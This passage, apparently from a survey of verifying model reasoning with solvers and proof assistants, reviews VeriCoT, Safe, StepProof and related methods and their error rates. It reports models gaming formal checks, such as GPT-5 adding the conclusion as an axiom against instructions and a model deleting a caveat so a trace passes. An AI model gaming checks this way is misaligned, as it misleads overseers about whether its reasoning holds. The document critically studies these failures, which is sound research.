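If the trace had claimed "Charlie is at most 15", the correct verdict would be that the step is unsupported, because the premise is only that Charlie is at most 18. If he were 17, the premise would be true and the claim false, so the claim doesn't follow. If he were 10, both would be true, so they don't contradict each other. Feng and colleagues wrongly say that their method would report the claim as inconsistent because the premise contradicts it.

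The solver can find a contradiction only if the premises also set a lower limit on age, such as the current year minus the birth year, minus one. Charlie would then be at least 17 in 2023, which contradicts "at most 15."

VeriCoT can also miss a contradiction because it tests for one before it generates new premises, when the conflicting fact may not yet be in the store. This happens in one of the ProofWriter examples that Feng and colleagues print. The trace includes the claim that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". This contradicts the puzzle, in which the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT labels the claim "ungrounded".

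The step fails whether it is labeled "ungrounded" or "contradiction", so the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to accept or reject the trace. It can matter when a model uses the label to revise its work, because the model might look for a missing reason if the step is ungrounded, but a contradiction means the claim is false given the facts.

A consistency test can also succeed for an unhelpful reason. In another printed example, the model is asked whether connexin hemichannels, a type of channel in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. In the first trace, it claims that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. VeriCoT correctly finds a contradiction, because under its premises these channels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and the large ones are heavier.

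The model then revises the trace to discuss Cx43, a particular connexin, and the new trace passes. But its premises are that Cx43 channels are hemichannels, that they admit large molecules, and that large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. Together with the same weight limit, these can all be true only if there are no Cx43 channels or no large molecules. The solver allows that case because no premise requires either to exist. In the final step, the model concludes that a Cx43 channel capable of delivering drugs exists, which the printed premises don't entail. Either the example omits a premise or the step shouldn't have passed.

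### How much depends on the added premises

Most of VeriCoT's coverage comes from the premises the language model adds. Without them, the share of traces that pass falls from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 2.9% on BioASQ (a set of biomedical questions), and from 15.2% to 0.6%, or about two traces, on SARA (a set of tax-law questions).

A premise can make a step follow by repeating it. This is harmless for Charlie's birth year, which is in the question. It is less harmless in a printed example from SARA, which asks whether a section of the tax code applies to Bob's farm work. One step says that the section covers all agricultural labour. To support it, the model adds the premise that the section covers anyone who performs such labour, and labels this common sense. The step then follows, but whether the section covers all such labour is close to the legal question being asked.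 The solver can't settle that, so the step is justified only if the premise is acceptable.

Language models acting as judges rated 87 to 96% of the premises taken from the question or document as supported by it, depending on the dataset. They rated 84 to 93% of the commonsense premises as acceptable, but only 77 to 81% as necessary. These figures are for single premises, and a trace may need several. If each premise independently has a 93% chance of being acceptable, a trace with five premises has about a 70% chance that all of them are acceptable.

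### What passing says about the answer

We can also use Feng and colleagues' figures for traces that passed to work out how often traces that failed had the right final answer. On ProofWriter, 75.8 of every 100 traces had the right answer, and 42.5 of those passed. The other 33.3 were among the 54.8 traces that failed, so 61% of the failed traces had the right answer. The last column of the table gives this percentage for all three datasets.

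| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right, all traces | Right, if passed | Right, if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |

On ProofWriter, the verdict clearly helps predict whether the answer is right. It helps little on SARA and BioASQ, where the gaps could be due to chance. The gap on SARA is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points because only about 56 traces passed. The gap on BioASQ is 4 points, with a margin of about 9.

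This makes sense given how the datasets differ. A ProofWriter puzzle states all its facts and rules, so a trace that fails the check has often made an unjustified inference. In tax law and biomedicine, a trace can fail because the model couldn't find or translate a premise that an expert would accept. VeriCoT rejected 84% of the right answers on SARA and 74% on BioASQ, compared with 44% on ProofWriter. The method is therefore best at predicting whether an answer is right on the problems that are also easiest to translate in full.

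Feng and colleagues use "precision" for the share of traces passing the check that reach the right answer, but this doesn't measure whether the steps are valid. Some of the rejected traces with right answers probably contain a real error. The correct answer to every question in their ProofWriter test set is either "true" or "false", so a trace with a bad inference can easily reach it by luck. A valid trace can also reach a wrong answer if one of its premises is false. To find out how well VeriCoT detects invalid steps, someone would need to label the steps by hand and compare those labels with VeriCoT's results.

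### Revising and training on the verdicts

When a trace fails, Feng and colleagues show the model the failed steps, the premises, the formulas and the solver's results, and ask it to revise its reasoning. The table compares results before and after revision for a version of this method that doesn't use the judge.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right, if passed | Right, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
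| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |

Many more traces passed, but the answers were about as accurate as before. On ProofWriter, the number of wrong answers that passed rose from 2.7 to 6.0 per 100 traces. Including the judge's assessments changed little.

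So the revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify. Sometimes this also improved the reasoning, as when the model removed the false claim about the mouse and the tiger. But a model can also make a trace pass by deleting something useful. In the example about farm work, VeriCoT could not translate a step saying that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because Alice is an American employer. The model dropped the caveat, and the revised trace passed.

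Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They fine-tuned it on about 1,200 traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chosen either at random or because they passed. On ProofWriter, its accuracy went from 47.5% to 51.1% with passed traces and to 47.3% with random ones. On BioASQ, it went from 77.4% to 79.7% with passed traces and to 78.5% with random ones. The passed traces contain a larger share of right answers, which may explain the advantage. Where the answers are known, fine-tuning only on traces with right answers would be a useful comparison.

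They then trained the model further on about 900 pairs of traces, each with one that passed and one that failed, to make it prefer traces that pass. The share of its traces that passed rose by about four points on both datasets, but accuracy changed by less than one point.

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds a comparison with training on final answers. After four steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, the model reached 58.5% on ProofWriter, compared with 51.8% for the method with pairs. Also rewarding traces that passed VeriCoT raised this to 59.5%, a difference of about four problems in 400. On BioASQ, the extra reward raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%, but the method with pairs reached 79.4%. Four steps is too little training to say which approach is better in the long run.

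### When the solver cannot decide

A solver can also return "unknown" or run out of time. This can happen when rules begin with "for every", but not in problems like the hall problem, which has only fixed numbers and simple sums. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always decide whether one statement in first-order logic follows from others.

For example, the rule "behind every row is a row with more seats" doesn't imply that some row has exactly 100 seats, since the rows could have 21, 23, 25 seats and so on. But any arrangement that satisfies the rule has infinitely many rows, so a solver that looks for a counterexample by adding rows one at a time will never finish.

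In first-order logic without arithmetic, a complete search will eventually find a proof if the step follows, but it may run forever if the step doesn't. A time-out is therefore only weak evidence that the step doesn't follow, because the search might have found a proof with more time.

A checker that passes undecided steps is no longer sound, but rejecting them raises false alarms. VeriCoT's formulas can contain "for every", so the solver may return "unknown", but none of VeriCoT's three failure labels covers that result. Since VeriCoT passes a step only if the solver shows that it follows, it would presumably label an undecided step "ungrounded", even if the step does follow and the solver could not prove it.

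Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, give undecided steps partial credit. Their method checks each step as the model writes it. The model has to state the facts it uses, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. Each step then receives a score:

**score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification**

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem or acceptable common sense and can all be true together, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the premises contradict it or the formula is still malformed after several attempts, and a value α between 0 and 1 if the result is undecided. The weight λ sets how much fidelity counts. If λ and α were both 0.5, a step with good premises would score 0.75 if undecided and 0.5 if contradicted. When a step's score or the running average is too low, the model receives a short explanation and rewrites the step.

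These rules have no separate score for a step that is consistent with its premises but definitely doesn't follow from them. If LogicTrack counts such a step as undecided, an unjustified inference gets the same partial credit as a valid one that the solver couldn't prove in time.

Like VeriCoT's revisions, this method improved verification more reliably than accuracy. On ProofWriter, the share of unverified steps fell for all seven models. Accuracy rose for three of them, with the largest gain for GPT-4o-mini, from 54.3% to 79.9%. It fell by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for the other four.

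An unverified step also isn't necessarily bad. On PrOntoQA, before any rewriting, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly, but 64% of its steps were unverified. GPT-5-nano answered all of them correctly with only 11% unverified. Gemini is unlikely to have reasoned so much worse and still got almost every answer right, so the difference probably has more to do with how the two models write their steps and how easily those steps translate into formulas.

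### Which premises the model used

The methods above test whether a step follows from the available facts, but not whether the model used those facts. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) tries to test both, for questions that come with a supporting text. It converts the facts in the text and each step of the trace into simple logical statements, then uses counterfactual attribution to estimate which facts the model relied on when it wrote the step. An SMT solver and a language model then together judge whether the facts support the step.

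Pramanik and colleagues score each step for groundedness, validity and utility, and combine these scores into a single faithfulness score. They call a step grounded if the full text supports it, and valid if the facts the model relied on support it.

Suppose a model correctly writes that the hall has 240 open seats, but the attribution indicates that it relied only on the sentence about 14 rows of 20. The step is grounded because the whole question supports it. It isn't valid in this sense, because 14 rows of 20 would give 280 seats. The model may have memorized the number from a similar problem. VeriCoT would pass the step, since it can add the closed rows as a premise whether or not the model used them.

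On the question-answering datasets OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA, NSF-CoT outperformed three other ways of testing faithfulness: causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring. But it has weaker guarantees than a solver alone, because attribution only estimates what the model used, and a language model's judgement that a fact supports a step is not a proof.

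## Proving steps in a proof assistant

Z3 handles steps about fixed numbers and simple rules well, but mathematical traces also contain claims like "n < 2ⁿ for every whole number n". A solver can confirm this for any particular n. To prove it for every n, we need induction, which means proving the claim for n = 0 and then proving that if it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1. SMT solvers don't usually search for inductive proofs, but induction is a standard proof method in Lean and in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant.

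Proof assistants also cover much more of mathematics than solvers do. Lean has a large shared library of definitions and theorems, so we can write a step about prime numbers or continuous functions without defining them again. Others can also recheck the proof, whereas a solver often gives only the verdict "unsat", which we have to trust. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every inference in the proof, and a sceptic can run a different checker on it. The Lean project's timeline for 2026 lists a public benchmark of such independent checkers.

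But someone has to find a proof as well as translate the step. Language models can also find proofs, and one that specializes in writing them is called a prover.

### Two steps as Lean statements

The claim that the hall has 240 open seats could look as follows in Lean:

```lean
theorem open_seats (rows closed openRows seats : ℕ)
    (h₁ : rows = 14) (h₂ : closed = 2)
    (h₃ : openRows = rows - closed)
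    (h₄ : seats = 20 * openRows) :
    seats = 240 := by omega
```

The lines from h₁ to h₄ are the premises, and "seats = 240" is the claim. The proof is the single word "omega", the name of a built-in procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic. If we replaced 240 with 220, the value from trace A, the statement would be false and no proof would exist.

The inequality needs a longer proof:

```lean
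theorem below_power (n : ℕ) : n < 2 ^ n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Nat.pow_succ]
    omega
```

The "zero" line proves that 0 < 2⁰. The "succ" case starts from the assumption k < 2ᵏ, which Lean stores under the name "ih". The next line rewrites 2ᵏ⁺¹ as 2ᵏ × 2, and omega then derives k + 1 < 2ᵏ × 2 from the assumption. The translator writes everything before "by", and the prover writes everything after it.

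### From proofs of steps to a score

Safe, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies this to each step of a trace:

1. GPT-4o reads the problem and the steps so far, and either writes a Lean 4 statement that would support the latest step or replies that the step needs no check. It must write a statement for every numerical operation, however simple. It gets up to three attempts.
2. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an open prover from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof.
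3. Lean checks each attempt.

Every step ends in one of four states: no check needed, no valid statement, proved, or not proved. A small neural network takes the sequence of states and returns a score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it to predict whether a trace has the right final answer, using about 2,000 traces from 500 questions. They needed far fewer labels than the about 800,000 step labels in PRM800K, a dataset for training process reward models.

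They tested the score by best-of-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with four models from 2024. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly for each way of choosing among the five traces. Math-Shepherd is a process reward model, and ArmoRM is a reward model that scores a whole answer at once.

| How the trace is chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
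|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Formal states alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Math-Shepherd and ArmoRM | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe (formal states and a process reward model) | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| Any of the five is right | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

For Llama 3.1, the formal states alone beat a majority vote by 4.6 points, even though the network receives only two bits per step and none of the text. But they do worse than Math-Shepherd for all four models, so they are mainly useful in combination with other scores.

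Safe multiplies the two scores, with a weight, so that a very low score from either source counts heavily against a trace. For Llama 3.1 this gives 60.0%, 1.9 points more than Math-Shepherd alone. Most of that gain doesn't depend on formal proof, because combining Math-Shepherd with ArmoRM gives 59.6%, two problems fewer out of 500. Safe solves about three more problems than this pair for Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and about a dozen more for DeepSeek-Math. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to combining formal, backward-looking evidence with a forward-looking score. DeepSeek-Math's result supports that, but the other three differences are too small to be much evidence either way.

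The final score also has no formal guarantee, because the network only uses the pattern of successful and failed proofs to predict whether the final answer is correct. Lean guarantees only the statements that the prover proved. A trace with an unproved step can outrank one whose steps all have proofs. The network could also be using the number of steps, since models may write longer traces on harder problems. Training the same network on the number of steps alone would help test this.

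### What the proofs cost

Safe made an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts per step, or about eight model calls. A process reward model needs one call per step, and the equation checker needs none. For five traces of ten steps each, Safe would make about 400 calls.

Liu and colleagues say that with a limit of eight proof attempts instead of 16, the prover averages 2.67 attempts and still proves over 80% of the statements. They use this to estimate that the method takes four to eight times as much computation as a process reward model. However, the averages for the two limits are inconsistent. Fewer than 20% of statements would need a ninth attempt, and each of those can use at most eight more. The higher limit should therefore add at most 1.6 attempts on average, but the reported difference is 4.3. The lower average might be too low, or the prover might have generated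 its attempts in batches.

The same computation could be used to sample more traces and choose among them with a reward model that needs less computation. Liu and colleagues found that the extra verification worked better for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For Llama 3, whose traces were often poor, sampling more could work just as well.

### Why a missing proof is not a refutation

Unlike a "sat" from Z3, a failed search for a Lean proof doesn't produce a counterexample. The search may have failed because the step is wrong, the translation into Lean is wrong, or the prover missed a proof that exists.

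FormalStep, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built with Safe, gives an idea of how often proof searches fail. They ran Llama 3.1 on 500 training problems and obtained 43,652 steps. GPT-4o wrote valid Lean statements for 30,809 of these, or 70.6% (they report 72.2%). The prover proved 25,017 of the statements, or 81.2%. So 57% of all steps ended with a proof, and some of the rest needed no check. The proof rate was between 79% and 82% for number theory, algebra, combinatorics and a mixed category, but 72.3% for geometry, which is harder to express in Lean.

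Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from traces with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. A failed proof is therefore some evidence that a trace's final answer is wrong, but far too little to reject the trace. Part of this weakness has nothing to do with Lean, since a trace with a wrong answer usually contains many correct steps. Translation into Lean probably accounts for another part. A language model judged that 5,733 of the statements matched their steps poorly, which is close to the 5,792 that went unproved, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many statements are in both groups.

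In a made-up example, a collection of traces has 900 correct steps and 100 wrong ones, and the translator gets 80% of each group right. The prover finds a proof for 95% of the correctly translated true steps and, we assume, for none of the bad translations. Then 180 correct steps fail because of translation and 36 because the prover finds no proof. All 100 wrong steps fail too, so only about a third of the 316 failed steps are wrong, even though the translator and the prover both work fairly well.

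The checker could learn more by also trying to prove the negation of the statement. For trace A's claim that the hall has 220 open seats, this means proving that the premises can hold while the number of seats is different from 220. The proof is easy, because 14 rows, 2 closed rows and 240 seats satisfy them. There are then three possible results:

- If the prover proves the statement, the statement is true.
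- If it proves the negation, the statement is false, so the fault lies in the step or in the translation.
- If it proves neither, the statement is still open, and the step should count as unchecked.

In the made-up example, this would separate the 36 correct steps that were too hard for the prover from wrong steps whose negation it can prove. It wouldn't separate the wrong steps from correct steps with a false translation, such as one that leaves out the closed rows. A person or another model would still have to compare each formal statement with the sentence it translates.

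Safe doesn't try to prove negations. Doing so would take fairly little extra compute, because only the 18.8% of statements without a proof would need it. Making 16 further attempts for each of these would add about three attempts per statement on average.

### Checking sentence by sentence in Isabelle

Safe turns each step into a separate theorem, while *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) builds one connected proof in Isabelle, a sentence at a time. A language model translates the next sentence, and Isabelle checks it together with the sentences it has already accepted. A failed sentence can be tried again without redoing the others. The user can also leave a sentence unproved for the time being and continue as if it were true, but everything proved from it then depends on that assumption.

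One of their examples simplifies √((x − 1)²) + |x − 2| for x between 1 and 2. The first step is √((x − 1)²) = x − 1. The equation checker could wrongly reject a step like this, but Isabelle accepts it because x > 1 is one of the premises.

In the main test, Llama 3 8B translated the solutions supplied with the GSM8K word problems. With one attempt per sentence, Isabelle verified 6.1% of the solutions in full, compared with 5.3% when the model translated the whole solution at once. Allowing up to ten retries for each failed sentence raised the 6.1% to 27.9%, and 49.5% of the solutions then had at least one verified sentence.

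The supplied solutions are meant to be correct, so if we used StepProof to reject solutions, nearly every failure here would be a false alarm. It would reject about 94% of correct solutions with one attempt and 72% with retries. The experiment doesn't measure how often StepProof would catch a wrong step, because the solutions contained hardly any.

Hu and colleagues think the main obstacle is how people write solutions, though a larger model would surely translate better and they used only Isabelle's basic library. One solution they print contains the sentence "Make sure you see why this is the case", which makes no claim. It also multiplies a congruence by 7 before explaining why this step is reversible. They edited 100 number theory solutions by hand, deleting sentences that make no claim and moving explanations ahead of the steps that need them. The share that Isabelle verified in full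 rose from 6% to 12%, though some of the rise may be due to there being fewer sentences to verify.

It is also slow. For solutions that passed, Isabelle took 130 seconds on average to check the proof, and the translation took about six seconds. Translating the whole solution at once increased these times to 215 and ten seconds.

### Keeping the structure without the formal language

Much research mathematics uses definitions that no formal library contains yet, and formalizing a paper can take experts months or years. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep the structure of a formal proof but write it in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument connecting them. The rewritten proof also records which modules depend on which others, and circular dependencies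 aren't allowed.

The same model then judges each module separately, assuming the results that module cites are correct. Another call combines the objections into a verdict. The user can set how strict this verdict is, so that a proof need not fail because of a typo. The procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it. More runs catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs. If each run wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, independently of the others, eight runs would reject about 34%.

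In one example, a solution to an olympiad problem proves that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma cites this result for the much stronger claim that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The two passages are far apart in the original solution, but the rewritten version given to the verifier puts the cited result right next to the argument that misuses it.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this with asking a model to find errors in the original proof:

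- On 200 competition proofs written by AI models, with GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier and eight runs, both approaches found about 90% of the wrong steps. The rewritten proofs led to 28% fewer false flags per proof.
- On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, rewriting found more of the errors, but both approaches still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs.
- On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, where expert referees had found 24 errors, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with rewriting and 54% without. About 77% of its flags matched a referee's error, against 76% without rewriting.

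The last result amounts to about 16 errors instead of 13. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, so the result gives little idea of how often the method would reject a correct proof. The results are more convincing together than individually because they all point in the same direction. Part of the benefit comes from the rewriting itself, since on the competition proofs, grading the rewritten proof in a single call also did better than grading the original.

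This approach loses the guarantee that a proof assistant provides, because a language model checks the modules instead of Lean's kernel. A module passes when the model finds no error in it.

### Stronger provers and the cost of a step

Safe's prover was good for 2024 but weak by current standards. With 16 × 6,400 samples, it proved 60.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of school, competition and undergraduate problems. It proved 3.4% of FIMO, a harder set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did much better on FormalStep, with only 16 attempts per statement, because a single step is usually far easier to prove than a whole problem.

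By 2026, AI systems were formalizing research mathematics. The Lean timeline includes a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that was formalized with Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc. In September 2026, Axiom Prover ranked first on the Lean project's leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 264 solved. The leaderboard relies on solutions submitted by outside participants. The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said it took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

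These results are for whole theorems, so they don't measure how much computation it takes to check a step of an ordinary trace. Safe's figures allow a rough estimate. If a new prover found every one of the 25,017 proofs at the first attempt but failed on the same 18.8% of statements, those failures would still use all 16 attempts, and the average per statement would fall only from 6.97 attempts to about 3.8. A stronger prover would surely prove some of those statements too, but many of them are probably unprovable because a wrong step or a bad translation made them false.

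To reduce computation further, the checker has to detect false statements quickly. A prover that could prove each statement or its negation in one or two attempts would reduce the total to two or three calls per step, including the translation. This might be realistic for school mathematics, though newer provers may use much more computation per call than a 7-billion-parameter model. Running a current prover on FormalStep's statements and their negations would show how many attempts it needs.

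A better prover also can't help with steps that are never translated into Lean statements. In FormalStep, these were 29.4% of all steps, including those that GPT-4o classified as needing no check.

### 722 manuscripts, some with formal proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company released Lean proofs for many of the results and promised more.

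About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That share may differ between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his area, considered seven of them relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

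OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on its result. Mint reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would have rejected an argument with that sign error before two more papers relied on it.

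Seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but that counts only what people found in a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

Even with a Lean proof, a reader has to compare the formal theorem with the claim in the manuscript, but this can be much less work than checking the argument. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about an earlier OpenAI release, points out that readers had twelve formal statements to compare instead of 249 pages to read. Each statement came with its exact Lean name and the axioms it used. Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important.

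The Lean proofs also don't cover the model's chain of thought. The model may have spent hours on false starts and wrong claims before it reached a proof, and OpenAI published only summaries of its reasoning, for ten of the results. Here the final answer is itself a proof, so checking it is a far stricter test than comparing a number with 180 in the hall problem. But it is still a final-answer check, done after the reasoning is over, whereas Safe and StepProof try to test the reasoning itself.

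## What a passed check does not show

When a solver or a proof assistant accepts a formula, we learn something about that formula. To conclude that a model's reasoning is sound, we need four more premises:

1. The formula means what the step in the trace means.
2. The premises behind the step are true.
3. The check covered every step that matters.
4. The written steps are what produced the answer.

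The first premise is the main concern for a reader of one of OpenAI's manuscripts with a Lean proof. Someone who relies on a chain of thought may need all four premises.

### Formulas that misstate a sentence

A formula can be well formed and provable and still misstate the sentence it translates. Here are two examples about the hall:

| Sentence | What the formula means | False step that now passes |
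|---|---|---|
| At most 200 people may enter. | At least 200 people may enter. | "A group of 230 may enter." |
| Every closed row is empty. | Every empty row is closed. | "Row 5 is empty, so it is closed." |

The most direct way to make a proof succeed is to assume the conclusion. Lean accepts this proof of trace A's false claim that the hall has 220 open seats:

```lean
axiom openRows : ℕ
axiom seats : ℕ
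axiom h₁ : openRows = 12
axiom h₂ : seats = 20 * openRows
axiom h₃ : seats = 220

theorem open_seats : seats = 220 := h₃
```

Lean checks that the theorem follows from the axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. It doesn't check whether h₃ appears in the question or whether the axioms can all be true together. Here they can't, because h₁ and h₂ give 240.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested how often models produce proofs like this. They gave 303 logic problems to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of these problems, 203 came from FOLIO, a set written in fairly natural English, and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem consists of some premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain given those premises. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove either the theorem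 or its negation.

When the models did all this in one pass and were free to choose the answer, they rarely forced a proof. On FOLIO, GPT-5 answered "uncertain" 43% of the time, although that is the right answer for only 34% of the problems. When either model answered "true" or "false", it was right 94 to 98% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also told the models which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false". A faithful translation can't support both answers unless the premises contradict each other, so proving both reveals a fault. This happened on 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of these problems were themselves faulty, and at most four remained after those were removed. Kim and colleagues therefore found no systematic gaming, which they define as translation errors that allow a proof that a faithful translation would not.

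It is less clear how many translations were bad. Claude Opus 4.5 examined 124 cases in which the proof compiled but the answer was wrong, and judged the translation faithful in 95. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, unless the problem is faulty or ambiguous or the model reports something other than what it proved. So either the datasets contain many such problems or the judge overlooked bad translations. It overlooked at least one, in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores.

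### Separating translation from proof

One precaution is to finalize the translation before attempting a proof. Kim and colleagues tried this with two calls to the same model. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it had to add a proof without changing them.

On FOLIO, the share of "true" and "false" answers that were right fell from 94% to 71% for GPT-5 and to 78% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs, despite the instruction not to. Of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself, 17 were general knowledge, 13 had no basis and 12 contradicted the other axioms. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. The design of the test may have encouraged this, because the second call couldn't repair a bad translation.

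A simple program can catch added axioms by comparing the file before and after the proof. But this doesn't help with DeepSeek-R1, which rarely changed the file and made its mistakes in the translation itself.

In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise and the conclusion the same formula. Its proof was therefore trivial and its answer, "true", was correct, so neither Lean nor a final-answer check could detect the mistranslation.

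### What translation costs in accuracy

Translation errors can lower accuracy more than a solver raises it. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on four datasets. Each model answered the questions directly and also wrote programs for Z3 to solve. The table shows the percentage of right answers on two of the datasets, first for direct answers and then with Z3.

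| Model | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9 → 94.2 | 94.5 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6 → 58.0 | 93.3 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2 → 49.4 | 92.5 → 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0 → 66.6 | 90.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 40.6 → 75.4 | 90.2 → 73.2 |

Using Z3 worked better in only 4 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and tied in one. It helped most on ProofWriter, where the premises are explicit and some models reasoned poorly without help. It hurt every model on FOLIO. The paper's abstract describes a 44.5-point loss on factual tasks, but that figure is o3-mini's loss on FOLIO, which tests logic.

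Z3 is very unlikely to make a mistake in such short deductions, so the losses must come mostly from the programs the models wrote. Newer models probably write better ones. GPT-5 got 85% of the FOLIO problems right in the one-pass Lean test by Kim and colleagues, although it could revise its code after compiler errors.

These accuracy figures combine two kinds of error with different consequences for someone checking a trace. A bad translation usually makes a true step fail, which is a false alarm. Less often, it makes a false step pass. False passes become more common if a checker keeps retranslating a step until a translation passes. For example, if each translation of a false step independently has a 5% chance of being provable, the step has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts and a 43% chance within eleven.

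Repeated attempts to prove a fixed formula, such as the 16 that Safe's prover makes, don't have this problem because Lean rejects every invalid proof. StepProof translates a failed sentence again up to ten times, which is riskier unless someone also checks the new translation.

### Ways to check a translation

One remedy is to translate the sentence several times and compare the results. If the formulas use the same names, a solver can determine exactly whether two of them are equivalent, meaning that no situation makes one true and the other false. If one translation of the entry rule is n ≤ 200 and another is n ≥ 200, the solver will find a value where they differ, such as n = 100, and a person can decide which translation is right.

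Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If DeepSeek-R1 always reads "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", all its translations will agree. Ganguly and colleagues tested a simpler version of this remedy. They had Z3 solve several programs for the same question and used how much the answers agreed to predict whether the answer was right. In four combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.74, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

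They also measured how much the grammar of the programs varied between samples, expecting more variation when a model was uncertain how to express a sentence. This score had an AUROC of 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same dataset.

The AUROC of 0.93 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used about 100 questions and o3-mini got nearly all of them right. Another score in the same test ranked the answers no better than chance, yet the average error rate among the answers it kept was only 0.7%, which suggests that there were only one or two wrong answers to detect. The score with the 0.93 AUROC may just have happened to rank one wrong answer near the bottom.

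Another remedy is back-translation, in which a second model translates the formula into English from the formula alone. A person or a third model then compares the result with the original sentence. This makes it easy to notice the difference between "at least 200 people may enter" and "at most 200 people may enter", or between "a design that Max adores" and "a design by Max".

But back-translation relies on the names in the formula, which have no meaning for the solver. The solver would return the same result if we replaced "closed" with "purple" throughout. If a translator uses the name "closed" for two different conditions, each formula may look right in English even though the solver treats the two conditions as one.

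Kim and colleagues point out that we can't measure the model's translation against a known correct one, because the model invents the names and axioms for each new problem and there is no standard translation.

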